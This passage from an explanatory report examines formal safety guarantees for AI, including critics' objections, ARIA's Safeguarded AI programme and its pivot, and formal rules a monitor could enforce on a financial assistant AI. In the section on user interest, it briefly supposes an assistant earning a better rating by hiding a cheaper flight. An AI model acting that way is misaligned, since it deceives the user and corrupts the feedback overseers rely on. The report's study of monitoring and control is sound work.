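Critics also argue that proofs of safety in the real world would be so valuable that we would expect to see a few by now if they were feasible. Companies have spent heavily on self-driving cars, and formal methods help to check parts of their software, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash. This objection is weaker than the other two, since proofs have been scarce partly because they take so much expert labour, and AI may reduce the labour needed. But making proofs easier to produce would not fill the gaps in our knowledge of biology.

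Defenders of the approach reply that the critics attack a target nobody needs to reach. The aims they have in mind are narrower: a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or a synthesizer that can't make certain listed pathogens. If *s* ⊑ *o* means that sequence *s* occurs somewhere in order *o*, a simple rule for the synthesizer is:

∀ *o* : Printed. ∀ *s* ∈ Listed. ¬(*s* ⊑ *o*)

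This check needs no model of the human body. A program compares strings of letters, and a developer can prove that it refuses every match. Biology therefore doesn't make all such guarantees impossible, but this one covers only sequences that match the list. A customer could order two halves of a listed sequence and join them later, or change some letters in ways that leave the resulting protein the same. Whoever writes the list also has to know which sequences are dangerous, and that still requires some biology.

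Hatfield-Dodds's argument extends beyond DNA. He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing whether programs have stated properties. He says he likes formal verification and wants it in a portfolio of methods, but he objects that many papers claim too much for it. He cites the size of language models and their rounded arithmetic, and argues that proofs which treat this arithmetic as exact are irrelevant to the real model.

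He argues that the proposal's world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time on *threat modelling*, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't. Moving the problem can still be useful, because people can read, dispute and test a written world model, which they can't do with billions of weights. Ammann also proposes checking during operation whether observations still fit the model. If the tank's level rises while the pump is off, the model is wrong, and a monitor can raise the alarm before the tank overflows. This helps much less with harms that give no early sign.

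His last argument concerns plans to have AI write verified software instead of building generally capable AI. He approves of the software but doubts it can replace machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He also thinks a world with only AI tools would not last, because anyone could turn a tool into an agent simply by repeatedly asking it which action to take next and carrying out the answer.

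### Where Safeguarded AI stands

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest test of these ideas described in this report. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists £59 million of funding. The original thesis of early 2024 had two aims: to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through verified "gatekeepers".

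The programme has since moved the £18 million planned for a strand of machine-learning research into tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that he had stopped the strand because AI models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought many of the abilities it was meant to develop would soon arrive without it. The programme also dropped a second funding call for applications that combine software with physical systems, though existing projects of that kind continue.

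Ammann is now the director and Dalrymple advises. In her revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives up the gatekeeper agreement as a near-term aim because international consensus on it has become less likely. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where a funding call was open until 1 July 2026. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall, a program that decides which network traffic may pass. Verifying a firewall is much closer to verifying the daily cap than to proving that a drug is harmless, because each decision depends on recorded fields in a message. An earlier American programme, HACMS, had shown that verified components could withstand sustained attack by expert testers, including on a helicopter with people aboard.

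ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, the urgency of cyberattacks and the politics of gatekeepers. It doesn't cite a finding that world models are impossible, so the change doesn't concede the critics' case. Ammann still wants to extend the tools to energy grids, transport and medical devices. But so far the programme has not shown that guarantees about outcomes in such settings are practical, and its first demonstrations won't test the claim critics doubt most.

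### Requirement 7: acting in the user's interest

The last of the assistant's requirements is the one that most needs a model of consequences. A first attempt avoids consequences and relies on instructions:

∀ *x* : Action. ∃ *i* : Instruction. *i* ≺ *x* ∧ covers(*i*, *x*)

The formula requires every action the assistant takes to be covered by a user instruction. Whether an instruction covers an action is a matter of judgment, but suppose the monitor always judges correctly. If the user tells the assistant to pay a fraudulent invoice, paying it satisfies the formula. An assistant that ignores every instruction and does nothing also satisfies it, because there is no action to cover.

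The next attempt uses outcomes. Let *U* be a number that measures how good an outcome is for the user, and let E be its average value according to a world model:

∀ *x* : Action. E[*U* | *x*] ≥ E[*U* | nothing]

No action may leave the user worse off on average than inaction would. Suppose a trip is worth 1,000 to the user, and the assistant finds the same flight for 300 and for 900. Booking the dear ticket leaves the user 100 better off than staying at home, so the formula allows it, although the cheap one would have left them 700 better off. A stricter version requires the best available action:

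∀ *x* : Action. E[*U* | *x*] = max over available *y* of E[*U* | *y*]

If waiting counts as an available action, this also rules out neglect, such as the assistant leaving a bill unpaid when paying it would be better.

The assistant's choice now depends on *U*. If *U* is the user's savings, the assistant should cancel the home insurance, because premiums cost more on average than the insurer pays out. The developer can give large losses extra weight, but the right amount depends on how the user feels about risk. Savings also leave out the user's friends, health and free time, as well as harm to other people. Ammann treats choices about acceptable risk and competing preferences as an open problem for the programme, and wants methods that help people state their preferences and that combine those preferences when people disagree.

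One could avoid *U* by asking the user at the end of each run whether they are satisfied. But by then the money is spent, and the user's answer is based on a report the assistant wrote. If an assistant books the more expensive of two flights, it will get a better rating by hiding the cheaper one than by mentioning it afterwards. Asking what the user would say if they knew everything fixes this problem, but no log contains that answer.

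So nobody can hand a monitor a formula for the whole requirement. Parts of it have narrower substitutes that use recorded facts:

| Part of the user's interest | Substitute rule | What the rule leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Money for fixed bills | After any transfer, the balance covers all listed bills due within 14 days | Bills missing from the list |
| Fair prices | No purchase costs more than the lowest price found that day for the same product code | Quality, delivery and whether the user needs the product |
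| Room to change plans | Without approval, the assistant makes only bookings with free cancellation | Bookings that nobody remembers to cancel |
| Loyalty | The assistant's search tools return no information about sellers' commissions | Search rankings that sellers have paid to influence |
| Honest reports | A fixed template reports each payment from the bank's record | Anything the assistant writes in its own words |

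The rule about bills would have prevented the missed rent. The transfer to the builder would have left a balance of 600, which is less than the rent, so the monitor would have blocked it. The rule doesn't require an estimate of when the salary will arrive, but it also blocks such transfers in months when the salary arrives on time, and the user then has to decide whether to override it. The loyalty rule, like the free-or-busy calendar, withholds information that should have no influence.

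None of these rules makes the assistant act. If it fails to pay the electricity bill, a monitor has no action to refuse. A developer can run a small, separate program on a schedule to read the list of bills and alert the user two days before an unpaid one is due. The alert doesn't depend on the language model, but it only helps if the bill is on the list and the user reads the alert.
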